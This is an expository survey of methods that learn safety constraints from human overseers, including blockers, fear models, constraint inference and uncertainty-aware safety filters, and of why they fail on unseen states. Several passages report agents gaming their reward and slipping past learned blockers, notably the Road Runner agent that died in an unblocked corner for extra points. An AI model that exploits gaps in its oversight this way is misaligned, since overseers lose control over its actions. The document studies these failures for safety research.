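If people want different things but share some prohibitions, a model may be able to learn the prohibitions from their combined preferences. Lin and Brown assume that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty is large enough, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. For episodes of 50 steps with personal rewards between -1 and 1 per step, a penalty above 100 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited data from such a group also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

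But the model also learns personal preferences, and a large majority can determine its whole ranking. The share needed depends on how far apart the majority ranks the trajectories people disagree about. In a set of 100 trajectories, if the majority always ranks at least 50 others between two disputed ones, a majority above 66% is enough. An agent that uses the learned reward for a new task may then pursue what the majority wanted instead of the task.

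Lin and Brown avoid this by learning several policies that reflect different users' preferences. For a new task, a second policy switches between them to earn the most task reward. Because every policy respects the shared prohibition, the combination should too. They tested two versions in six simulated environments. On average, the new agents had 2% or 3% as many violations as an agent that pursued only the task reward, and earned about 92% as much reward as one that knew the true safety rule. These results barely changed when one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others.

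The researchers generated all the preferences from formulas that included the same safety rule, so the experiments tested whether the method can recover an existing consensus. Randomly reversing some preferences made the agents less safe. The method has no way to resolve disagreements about safety itself, such as those among the psychiatrists, who disagreed most strongly about suicide and self-harm.

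## Do these methods avoid having to know human values first?

Learning from interventions seems to work without a full theory of what people want, which nobody has managed to write down. An overseer can stop the delivery robot at the stairwell without explaining what a parcel, a robot or a broken leg is worth. But each method depends on choices its designer makes before the first label, and some of those choices are judgments about what matters.

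### The case that recognition is enough

In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer only had to tell catastrophic actions from merely poor ones.

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano (2016) built a general model on a similar idea. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, a judge can decide whether any transcript is catastrophic. The judge is not available during real episodes, where a single catastrophe counts as failure. The agent should also earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

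The judge can also assess invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the world. The designer searches for imagined situations in which the agent would cause a catastrophe, and trains the agent on them with a reward of -1. A person could judge the robot's fall catastrophic from a description alone, whereas a fear model needs real falls. Searching every possible situation would take far too long, so any practical version has to search selectively.

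Labeling outcomes as catastrophic or not is a much smaller task than stating one's preferences, because the judge never has to compare two acceptable outcomes. Twenty possible outcomes can be labeled in about a million ways, but they can be ranked in more than two billion billion ways. Even a full ranking wouldn't show how much better one outcome is than the next.

The yes/no question still requires some judgment about values. Christiano wants a transcript marked as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that we could expect it to cope. If a visitor kicks the robot down the stairs, the outcome is bad, but the robot made no bad decision. Christiano also assumes that some policy never leads to a catastrophic transcript. A reader's comment on the post explains that this assumption fails if the judge looks only at outcomes, because an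 environment that can do anything can produce a terrible outcome whatever the agent does. The judge may therefore have to ask whether the agent could have known that its actions would cause harm. That requires a view on how much risk is reasonable, and people with different values will disagree about that.

Christiano doesn't think a human judge is enough for powerful systems, because the systems' catastrophic actions might look inoffensive. The judge's problem is mainly a lack of knowledge, since they would object if they understood what the action would do. Christiano proposes replacing the lone judge with a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training.

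### Values in the designer's choices

The table lists the main choices that a designer makes for each kind of method.

| Choice | Blocking | Labelling | Demonstrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal reward (or task reward) | What the agent pursues within the permitted actions | What the agent weighs against fear | Which untaken routes count as tempting |
| Features | What the blocker can observe | What the fear model can observe | What a constraint can depend on |
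| Allowed hypotheses | Patterns that the network can learn | The same, plus the fear radius | Single states, regions, formulas or networks |
| Penalty size | The cost of proposing a blocked action | The fear factor | How strictly the agent must obey the learned constraint |
| Fallback action | What replaces a blocked action | None, because the agent still chooses | What to do if no permitted route remains |
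| Assumed rationality | The overseer notices every catastrophe in time | The labeller recognises harm afterwards | How reliably the person picks the best route |

Some of these choices are purely technical, such as the number of layers in the Pong blocker. A choice involves values when two designers who agree on all the facts could still disagree about it.

The nominal reward is the clearest example. Suppose people in the building dislike the noise the robot makes in the stairwell, and avoiding the noise is worth 2 per trip. A designer who counts the noise gives the stairwell route a reward of -4 instead of -2. The corridor, at -3, is then the best route, so the reward alone explains ten trips along it. A designer who leaves out the noise will infer from the same trips that the stairwell is forbidden.

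Constraint inference can also fail to separate what people want from what their machines can do. Scobee and Sastry count behaviour as constrained if it is either prohibited or infeasible. In their example, a general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². One car never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerates at more than 4 m/s², because its engine is too weak. Both limits are constraints in this framework, but only the speed limit reflects what people want. If a car with a stronger engine inherits both, it will keep to the old engine's acceleration limit unnecessarily. To remove that limit, the designer must already know which of the two reflects what people want.

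The designer also decides which constraints the algorithm may consider. Scobee and Sastry discuss using a library of plausible constraints, drawn from knowledge of the system, to keep their method from forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated. Someone has to decide which constraints are plausible. *Online Learning 2*, an essay on learning with catastrophes, gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid them. It also includes a warning that it may be very difficult to find a hypothesis about where catastrophes are that has even "a grain of truth".

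Whoever sets the size of the penalty decides how much reward, if any, could make up for a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues ruled out any such trade by setting the penalty above the best score an agent could reach, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner. A fear factor of 0.5 allows such trades, and the Seaquest agents may have made them.

A fallback action requires the designer to know what is safe. In Pong, "up" was always safe because the forbidden zone was at the bottom. Braking a car is usually safe in a car park but can be deadly in the fast lane of a motorway. If every available action hurts someone, the designer has to decide who gets hurt when choosing the fallback.

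### What behaviour alone cannot show

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a system could not avoid these choices by learning everything from behaviour, including the person's goals and how well they pursue them. They describe a person by a reward function, which contains what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

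Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, any reward function is compatible with that policy, given a suitable planner. Three explanations fit any person at all:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy automatically.
- The person wants only to perform exactly the actions they do perform, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and fails every time.

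An agent that tries to serve this person could therefore do great harm. Whatever it does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

More observation does not help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any explanation of the policy is enough to compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations above. All three are therefore about as short as the shortest explanation.

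A sensible explanation, they argue, is probably much longer, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to record such effects as errors and give their size. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the sensible explanation could turn out to be the shortest. Even then, a preference for simplicity would not distinguish it from an explanation in which the person wants the opposite of everything and plans in exactly the wrong way, because that adds only two minus signs.

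A blocker only has to predict the overseer's decisions. An overseer who hates falls and prevents them makes the same decisions as one who loves falls but always prevents them by mistake, so on familiar states the blocker can copy either without knowing which it is. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes predicting what people do from working out what they want in order to satisfy it. This ambiguity becomes dangerous when a system pursues the second aim and uses the inferred preferences to do something the person has not done.

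### A prohibition, a dislike or a mistake

Constraint inference is in that position, because learned constraints are meant to be used for new tasks. Suppose again that a person has sent the robot down the corridor ten times. Then the corridor closes for repairs, leaving only the stairwell route, at -2, and the laboratory route, at -5. The right choice depends on why the person avoided the stairwell. Assume that the laboratory is allowed and that the person always picks the route they believe is best.

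| Why the person avoided the stairwell | Best route with the corridor closed |
|---|---|
| It is forbidden | Laboratory |
| They dislike it, at a cost of 1.5 per trip | Stairwell, for a total of -3.5 |
| They dislike it, at a cost of 10 per trip | Laboratory |
| They wrongly believe its door is locked | Stairwell, for a total of -2 |

All four explanations fit the ten trips perfectly. If the person instead chooses with some randomness, as in Scobee and Sastry's model, the trips are evidence against the mild dislike, because someone with only a mild dislike would probably have taken the stairwell at least once. We still can't tell a strong dislike from a prohibition using these trips.

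They can't rule out the mistake either, and the model of random choice is misleading here. It treats each trip as a separate decision with its own chance of error, which is why ten trips seemed to make a prohibition about 200,000 times as likely as no prohibition. Someone who wrongly believes the door is locked makes the same error on every trip, so the last nine trips add almost nothing to the first. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people deviate from rationality in systematic ways, and such errors mislead any method that assumes only random ones.

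### When constraint inference is reward inference

Under certain conditions, constraint inference is equivalent to ordinary reward inference. Like *Safe RLHF*, many constraint methods train an agent to maximise reward - λ × cost and adjust the weight λ to keep the cost within a limit. When the cost function is also unknown, the method has to solve three nested problems to find the cost, the weight and the policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that only the product of weight and cost affects the agent. A cost of 2 at the stairwell with a weight of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 6 with a weight of 1. If the set of allowed cost functions includes every positive multiple of each function in it, the method can drop λ and learn the product directly.

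They also prove the stronger result that a standard reward-inference method solves the constraint problem if rewards and costs are both weighted sums of the same features and some technical conditions hold. The method finds a total reward that explains the demonstrations, and subtracting the known task reward leaves the constraint. In the delivery example, it might give the stairwell route a total of -3.5. Subtracting the known -2 leaves a learned constraint of -1.5, which is indistinguishable from a mild dislike of the route.

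Hugessen and colleagues compared a reward-inference method with an implementation of the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of a forbidden range of positions. The full version of their reward-inference method earned more reward before the first violation and had fewer episodes with violations, on nearly every summary measure. They don't conclude that reward inference is always better, because the comparison also involved different learning algorithms and results varied considerably between training runs. In another test, both methods kept violations near zero even when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations for a running robot broke the constraint.

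Liu and colleagues reply that the two approaches differ once the environment changes. A penalty that was large enough during training can be too small when the rewards change, as Yue and colleagues also showed. The designer could convert the penalty back into a constraint, but would first have to find the right λ, which amounts to solving the constrained problem. Hugessen and colleagues agree that a new task needs a new weight, but do not think this makes the constraint transfer less well.

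So the demonstrations show an aversion of uncertain strength, and the designer decides whether to treat it as absolute. But the equivalence does not cover a classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1, because doubling a score of 1 gives a value outside that range. Qadri and colleagues also note that the result is about learning from a single task. With several tasks, a person may reveal how strong an aversion is. If they still avoid the stairwell when it would save 50, a dislike would need a penalty of at least 50 to explain the choice. Their choices still could not distinguish a prohibition from an even stronger dislike, and someone who believes the door is locked would avoid the stairwell however much it saved.

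### What the Pong blocker learned

The forbidden zone in Pong was harmless and arbitrary, and Saunders and colleagues could presumably have chosen the top of the screen instead and trained an equally good blocker. The blocker's success is therefore evidence that a method can enforce a human judgment without representing why people made it.

The result is also no evidence that the blocker understood harm, because the rule involved no harm. If the designers turned the screen upside down, the training labels would not determine whether the rule should follow the paddle's position on the screen or in the game. A person could decide only by knowing the rule's purpose, and it had none outside the experiment.

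Road Runner is a better test because losing a life is bad in the game itself. The blocker did not stop every death there. Saunders and colleagues suggest that overseers could also explain what caused a catastrophe. This would take more of the overseers' time, but might let the blocker learn a reliable rule from fewer examples.

### When modest assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of what they call normative assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to learn preferences. These are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of them, because they often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and behaviour alone can't support those judgments. One promising attempt they describe starts by assuming that a person makes only random errors and then adjusts its model of the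 planner to fit systematic ones. *Simplified preferences needed simplified preferences* makes the related point that someone has to define, at least partly, what a reasonable set of goals is.

To learn that a robot shouldn't fall down the stairs, it is enough to assume that overseers block what they consider bad, can see the stairs, and don't secretly want the robot to fall. Almost everyone would accept these assumptions, and the remaining explanations of the overseers' interventions all lead to stopping at the edge.

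Modest assumptions are not enough when the remaining explanations lead to different actions, as they did when the corridor closed, or when overseers disagree about the harm itself, as the three psychiatrists did about chatbot replies on suicide. A designer who trains a classifier on the psychiatrists' ratings has to choose whose standard to use or how to combine their standards.

Another reply is that mistakes about values do little damage if the system errs on the side of caution. Evidence supports this where there are many good alternatives. The injury filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences with almost no loss in story quality. In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. The overseers' rule forbade this, but the agent's score did not suffer, since the agent did not seem to use that strategy anyway. A more skilful agent might have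 lost points.

Caution can do more harm than good when stopping is also harmful. Suppose the delivery robot carries medicine in a hospital, each stopped delivery does 50 units of harm, and a cautious blocker wrongly stops 4% of trips. The blocker then does an average of 2 units of harm per trip. If it prevents a fall that would otherwise happen once in a thousand trips, it is worth having only if a fall does more than 2,000 units of harm. The designer has to decide whether one fall is worse than 40 patients going without their medicine, and can't learn this from a record of what the overseer blocked.

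## How do these methods fail on states the overseers never saw?

An agent under a blocker keeps learning, so it keeps reaching states that no overseer has judged. In the game Road Runner, one agent found a gap in its blocker this way and used it to earn extra points.

### The death in the top right corner

Saunders and colleagues counted every death on the first level of Road Runner as a catastrophe. The bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. Earlier agents had learned to die on purpose, because dying at the right moment makes the bird repeat part of the first level. It can earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. A blocker that prevented every death on the first level would rule this trick out.

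An early version of the blocker seemed to work at first. Deaths were rare apart from a few spikes, and the agent scored less during those spikes, so it had no incentive to repeat whatever caused them. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the bird moving along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waiting there for the coyote. The blocker still stopped the usual form of the trick but missed this one, presumably because a bird at the top of the screen looks unlike the examples in its training data.

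The gap also removed the penalty, because in this scheme the agent is penalized only when the blocker intervenes. Dying without being blocked led to more points here, so the agent had an incentive to return to the corner.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This large drop suggests that much of the failure came from wrong labels rather than too few examples. But the repair depended on someone noticing the problem, which is easy in a game that counts lost lives.

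### Four kinds of failure

The overseers had labelled many deaths caused by the coyote, and the death in the corner differed only in the bird's position. The delivery robot's blocker could fail in the same way if it learned to recognise the stairwell by day and the robot then reached it at night.

A catastrophe can also be of a kind that nobody has labelled. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid a circular region and a rectangular one. Its safety filter relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. The training data contained no recording of the car entering the rectangle. For such a drive, the world model predicted that the car would jump out of the rectangle to a safe place, so a filter that relied on this prediction would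 allow the drive. Extra recordings of the circle would not have corrected this. The delivery robot's laboratory may also contain kinds of danger that nobody has labelled.

A state can look familiar even though the rule for what is unsafe has changed. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter for a robot arm that receives its safety rule in words, such as "avoid the wine bottle". The bottle is an obstacle in one episode and harmless in the next. Because it looks the same in both, a blocker that received only the camera image would get one of them wrong.

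The same conflict can arise inside a model that has all the necessary information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) considers models whose internal representation puts a hazardous case and a safe one into the same cell. A filter that makes one decision per cell must then refuse the safe action to stop the hazardous one. A constraint learned on one machine can also fail on another with weaker brakes or a heavier load, because states that were safe on the first may be dangerous on the second.

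Finally, these methods fail when the overseer cannot perceive the harm. Seo and colleagues train their filter on labels for visible hazards only. Suppose the delivery robot rolls through a chemical spill in the laboratory and carries traces on its wheels into the next room. An overseer watching on video sees a wet floor and a successful delivery, and labels the trip safe. The blocker then learns from a wrong label even though the overseer watched the trip, and more labels from the same overseer would only reinforce the error.

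In some of the tests by Tabbara and colleagues, the learned filter's corrections also moved part or all of the robot arm out of the main camera's view. From then on, the images no longer fully showed the position of the arm that the filter was supposed to keep safe.

### Allow or forbid?

A blocker has to allow or block each action, even when its training data contains no evidence about the current state. Designers can make it allow everything that doesn't resemble a known catastrophe, or block everything that doesn't resemble known safe behaviour.

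Allowing unfamiliar states by default lets the agent find better ways of doing its task, but fails to block any new kind of catastrophe. Forbidding unfamiliar states prevents new catastrophes as long as the model recognises them as unfamiliar, but the agent can then do little except what people have already shown it.

Scobee and Sastry showed that, if nothing else limits the choice, the constraint that best fits the demonstrations forbids everything that no demonstration contains. After ten demonstrated trips down the corridor, the delivery robot would be forbidden to leave the corridor, or even to steer around a cleaning trolley if the person had never done so.

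A penalty on large constraints would counteract this. But Scobee and Sastry note that the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially. The 81 squares of their test grid alone allow 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, forbidden sets. This is one reason their algorithm adds small constraints one at a time. Whether it forbids places such as the laboratory, which the person had no reason to visit, then depends on its threshold.

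Experiments by Papadopoulos and Vouros show how much such settings matter. The table compares the neural-network method ICRL on Point Goal, under each of two groups of settings, with an unconstrained learner of the same kind.

| Point Goal | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Settings 1, no constraints | 23.6 | 61.0 |
| Settings 1, ICRL | 23.2 | 62.6 |
| Settings 2, no constraints | 26.7 | 57.2 |
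| Settings 2, ICRL | -0.5 | 42.8 |

With the first settings, the learned constraints changed almost nothing. With the second, they reduced violations by a quarter, but the agent no longer did the task. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that ICRL is prone to both errors because it scores whole trajectories, so a single unfamiliar step can rule out the steps around it. A trajectory with uncertain steps, scored at around 0.5, can still be attractive to the agent if its reward is high enough.

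### An emergency stop built from an expert's path

Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, use the strict default on purpose. They build an automatic emergency stop from the states that an expert visits:

1. Record several runs of the expert. Only the states matter, so a video without a record of the expert's actions can be enough.
2. For each state, estimate the probability that the expert visits it during a run.
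3. Remove the least visited states, as long as their probabilities add up to no more than a chosen allowance ξ.
4. Train an agent in the states that remain. If it leaves them, the episode ends and the agent gets no further reward.

The last step works as a punishment because all rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1. The delivery robot's rewards are negative, so it could score 0 by triggering the stop immediately, which beats the -3 it would get for using the corridor. The designer would have to shift the rewards first.

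If the remaining states include everything the expert ever visits, the best policy within them earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the designer removes states with a total probability of ξ, the loss compared with the expert is at most ξ × H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With 100 steps and ξ = 0.01, the agent loses at most 1 point out of a possible 100.

Estimating the probabilities from n recorded runs adds an error ε. The loss is then at most (ξ + ε) × H with a probability of at least

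1 - S × e^(-2ε²n/S²)

where S is the number of states. This guarantee is very weak. For 100 states and an error of 0.1, it takes about 3.8 million runs to reach 95% confidence.

In practice, Ainsworth and colleagues needed far fewer. On a slippery grid where the agent often slides sideways instead of moving in its chosen direction, as few as ten expert runs could produce a very good stop. Removing half of the states had only a minor effect on the final reward and made learning much faster. When they removed too many, the agent lost states it needed to reach the goal, and its reward fell further. The quality of the expert mattered little, as long as the recordings included enough useful states.

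A simple method, tested on two simulated physical tasks, records the lowest and highest value of each state variable and stops the agent outside that range. One task was to balance a pendulum. Without the stop, the agent at first spun the pendulum as fast as it could. In the other task, many running robots learned to flip over and scoot along the ground. Agents with the stop learned faster and more reliably in both tasks.

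These tests measured reward and learning speed rather than catastrophes. Also, a separate range for each variable only loosely defines which states are familiar. Suppose an expert drives at 20 m/s on the open road and at 1 m/s next to a wall. Both speeds and both positions are within the expert's ranges, so a stop based on these ranges would let a car drive toward the wall at 20 m/s. A more exact map of the states the expert visited would catch this.

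Even an exact map doesn't account for time. The starting point is always a familiar state, so the agent could stay there for the whole episode. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using a separate set of states for each time step, or limiting how often the agent may visit each state.

### What a perfect test score can show

Saunders and colleagues planned for the human to keep watching until the blocker performed well on labelled examples it hadn't been trained on. Suppose such a test contains 120 catastrophes, as many as the Pong blocker needed for training, and the blocker catches them all. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 - m)¹²⁰, which is about 5% when m is 2.5%. So at 95% confidence, a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 2.5%.

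Suppose the environment contains 100 independent ways of failing and the blocker has a 2.5% chance of missing each one. The probability that it misses at least one is 1 - 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. A larger test would help, but it takes a lot of human time. The table assumes the Pong overseer's labelling speed and share of catastrophes.

| Catastrophes in the test, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Chance that at least one of 100 ways gets through | Time to label the test |
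|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% | 92% | 4.4 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 111 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 1,107 hours |

These figures are pessimistic because the true miss rate may be much lower than the highest plausible one, and the ways of failing are unlikely to be independent. If a single weakness made the blocker miss either all 100 or none, the chance in the first row would be only 2.5%.

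The table is too optimistic in another respect, because a blocker can have a low average miss rate and still miss every catastrophe of a rare kind. If deaths in the top right corner made up one in a thousand of the catastrophes that overseers collect, a test with 120 catastrophes would have an 89% chance of containing none of them. A blocker that missed every such death could then get a perfect score.

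Some filters come with a formal guarantee. The one in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* accepts a hazard with at most a chosen probability, even if its classifier is poor, though it then has to refuse many safe actions too. The guarantee holds only if the hazards used to set the filter's threshold are exchangeable with those it meets in use, which roughly means that both come from the same source. The corner deaths would break this condition, because the agent started seeking them out only after 16 million frames of training.

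### Why a learning agent finds the gaps

A test samples states without regard to reward, but a learning agent returns to the states where it earned the most. Suppose there are 100 slightly different paths along the edge of the stairwell, and the blocker recognises 99 of them. A robot that picks among these paths at random gets past the blocker 1% of the time. The 99 recognised paths bring penalties, while the missed one earns -2, which is better than the -3 for the corridor. A robot that maximises reward will eventually take the missed path on every trip, even though the blocker still recognises the other 99.

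Saunders and colleagues describe the Road Runner agent as randomly searching for adversarial examples. The agent only has to stumble on one gap that earns reward and learn from it, which requires no intention to deceive. People who search on purpose can also find gaps that tests miss, as a researcher did with Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier.

The Pong blocker still worked against an agent that had learned to seek the forbidden zone, but only a modified version of the game had rewarded that agent for entering it. Road Runner is the harder test because the agent earned points by getting past the blocker.

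Lipton and colleagues account for part of this problem in an appendix about their fear model. Their theorem on errors in the fear model assumes that the agent visits the same states as those the model learned from. In practice, each update to the fear model changes the policy, and the new policy visits different states. This adds an error term. Leaving out constants and using the same discount factor throughout, it is

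extra error = λ × Σ |new share of time in s - old share of time in s|

where λ is the fear factor and the sum covers all states s. Suppose an update leads the delivery robot to spend a tenth of its time in the laboratory instead of the corridor. One share rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, so the sum is 0.2. With rewards between 0 and 1, a fear factor of 0.5 gives an extra error of 0.1. A fear factor of 40 gives 8, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. (The appendix prints the term without the factor 1 - γ that the theorem applies to its other terms. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, that would make the term 100 times as large.)

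More labels reduce the theorem's original error but not the extra term, which allows for the fear model being wrong about every state the agent has moved to. That term shrinks only if the agent's behaviour stabilises. Lipton and colleagues expect this to happen as the fear model improves, but the Road Runner agent changed its behaviour abruptly after millions of quiet frames.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

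Seo and colleagues tested a filter that treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The filter measured unfamiliarity by how much several neural networks' predictions of an action's result differed. The table shows the outcomes from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
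|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Avoids the unfamiliar, trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Avoids both | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Avoids both, with a cruder measure of familiarity | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

A filter that avoided unfamiliar states as well as known failures reduced failures by a third compared with one that ignored unfamiliarity, but one attempt in five still failed, and the filter replaced five times as many actions. A filter trained only on successes did barely better than the one that ignored unfamiliarity, which is discouraging for methods that learn only from safe demonstrations, at least on a task like this one. A cruder measure of unfamiliarity, which didn't separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, produced the fewest failures, but the robot often ran out of time.

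The results also depend on where the designer sets the limit for "unfamiliar". In a test with the simulated car, the training data contained no failures. With a limit set from familiar recordings, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states. Raising the limit by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. Designers can use familiar recordings to estimate how often a given limit causes false alarms, but not how many unsafe states it misses.

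Seo and colleagues warn that a world model can also be wrong about situations that count as familiar. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes blind spots in existing filters, including theirs, that can lead to safety violations when the world model is wrong.

Tabbara and colleagues tested their filter on two tasks, moving a block and wiping a table, with objects that were not in its training data. In each scene, the arm had to avoid one object named in the rule but could touch another that was not named. A controller steered the arm towards one of the two objects, and a correct filter would stop it only in front of the named one.

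| | Touched the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% |

In the block-moving task, the filter almost stopped distinguishing between the two objects, and the gap between them shrank from 48 percentage points to 8. In the wiping task, the gap changed little, but the filter intervened less overall, so the arm hit more of the objects it was supposed to avoid.

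In a third task, the arm had to pick up coloured blocks in a given order. With three blocks, it kept to the order in 80% of runs with familiar colours and 82% with new ones. With four blocks, the rate fell from 64% with familiar colours to 44% with new ones. The filter builds on a large pretrained vision and language model that was probably trained on many such colours and objects, so the drop might be larger for ones that are also new to that model.

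Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether general AI models could replace the person who labels failures. They showed eleven models 250 images of failures and 250 of safe moments. A failure meant that the robot had disturbed an object it was told to avoid. The best model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe moments but only 56.4% of the failures. Two models labelled every image as safe. Newer models may do better, but some of these failures may be impossible to see in a single image, because a bottle that the arm has pushed a few centimetres can look just like one that hasn't moved.

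## What can be done about states no overseer has seen?

When the delivery robot reaches the laboratory door, its blocker has no label for the laboratory. The robot could ask someone before it goes in, or a person could have judged a simulated visit beforehand. An alarm could also sound when a trip starts to resemble earlier accidents, or the robot could avoid anything it doesn't recognise. Researchers have developed all four ideas in some detail.

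### Asking a mentor before acting

Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that can ask a mentor for help and learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes its own chance of avoiding catastrophe on a step, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. As the number of steps grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should approach zero.

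Local generalization, the assumption that advice carries over between similar situations, has an exact form here. If the agent copies what the mentor did in situation x' while it is in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

L × distance between x and x'

where L is a constant. Suppose L is 0.01 per metre, and the robot is two metres from the nearest spot where the mentor told it to go straight on. Going straight on then adds at most two percentage points to the mentor's risk.

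Even under this assumption, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof describes each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a tiny risk, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain without an answer. The agent has to guess there, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025%, so the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have been certain to survive.

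The agent can do better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a limited class. The VC dimension, one measure of how rich a class is, is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of actions. In the example, it is 10,000 and grows with T. If the VC dimension stays finite and the situations are reasonably spread out, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero. If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, the proof requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

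The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do, and it lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits how often the agent acts wrongly. To limit the harm that a wrong action can do, the algorithm also checks each action before taking it. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action, and asks the mentor for help if that situation is too different from the current one.

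A follow-up by Plaut and colleagues covers agents that also have to earn reward, in a world with unlimited states and no resets. They prove that the average reward the agent loses compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help can both approach zero. The proof relies on the agent never seeing the payoffs. Because the agent can't adapt to one kind of catastrophe, it has to be nearly as safe as the mentor for every kind that satisfies the assumption about similar states.

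The regret and the rate of asking may approach zero very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the follow-up's bounds on both shrink roughly as T^(-1/(2n+2)). To halve these bounds, the agent has to run 64 times as long when n is 2, and about 4 million times as long when n is 10. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The agent also needs a measure of similarity that reflects danger. In an X-ray example from Plaut and colleagues, the cancer risk jumps when a spot reaches 3 mm, so an agent that compares only sizes will treat a 3.1 mm spot like a 3 mm one and won't ask for help. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only some way to detect unfamiliar situations. That is reasonable for the laboratory, which looks unlike anything the robot has dealt with. It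 doesn't cover the wine bottle that is forbidden in one episode and harmless in the next, because the bottle looks the same on camera both times.

Finally, the guarantee compares the agent only with the mentor. If the mentor would steer through a chemical spill without noticing it, an agent with zero regret may do so too. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result also assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

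### Asking for help after a mistake

In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the agent asks later, when it is predicted to be stuck. The paper deals with irreversible states, from which the agent can't recover without a person, such as when a robot arm pushes an object off the table. Normally someone has to watch the whole time to notice these states. The paper's method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise them, and the agent calls for a reset when the estimated probability that its state is still reversible falls below 0.5. On entering an irreversible state, the agent also receives a reward lower than any the task offers.

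When the person comes to reset the robot, they also label its latest recording. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so they can start in the middle instead of checking every state. If the robot was already stuck there, the first irreversible state is in the first half or at the midpoint, and otherwise it is in the second half. Repeating this on the remaining section finds the first irreversible state among 1,000 with about ten labels. With this method, PAINT needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states in a simulated maze with trenches. The method doesn't work for dangers that pass, such as a near-fall from which the robot recovers.

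On two simulated manipulation tasks, PAINT's agent requested 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps, and its requests became less frequent as training went on. But the agent has to enter irreversible states to learn what they look like. In the maze, it moved at random after it predicted that it was stuck, because this produced more varied examples and improved learning. That is acceptable if the worst outcome is a mug on the floor, but not if the robot could fall down a stairwell and break.

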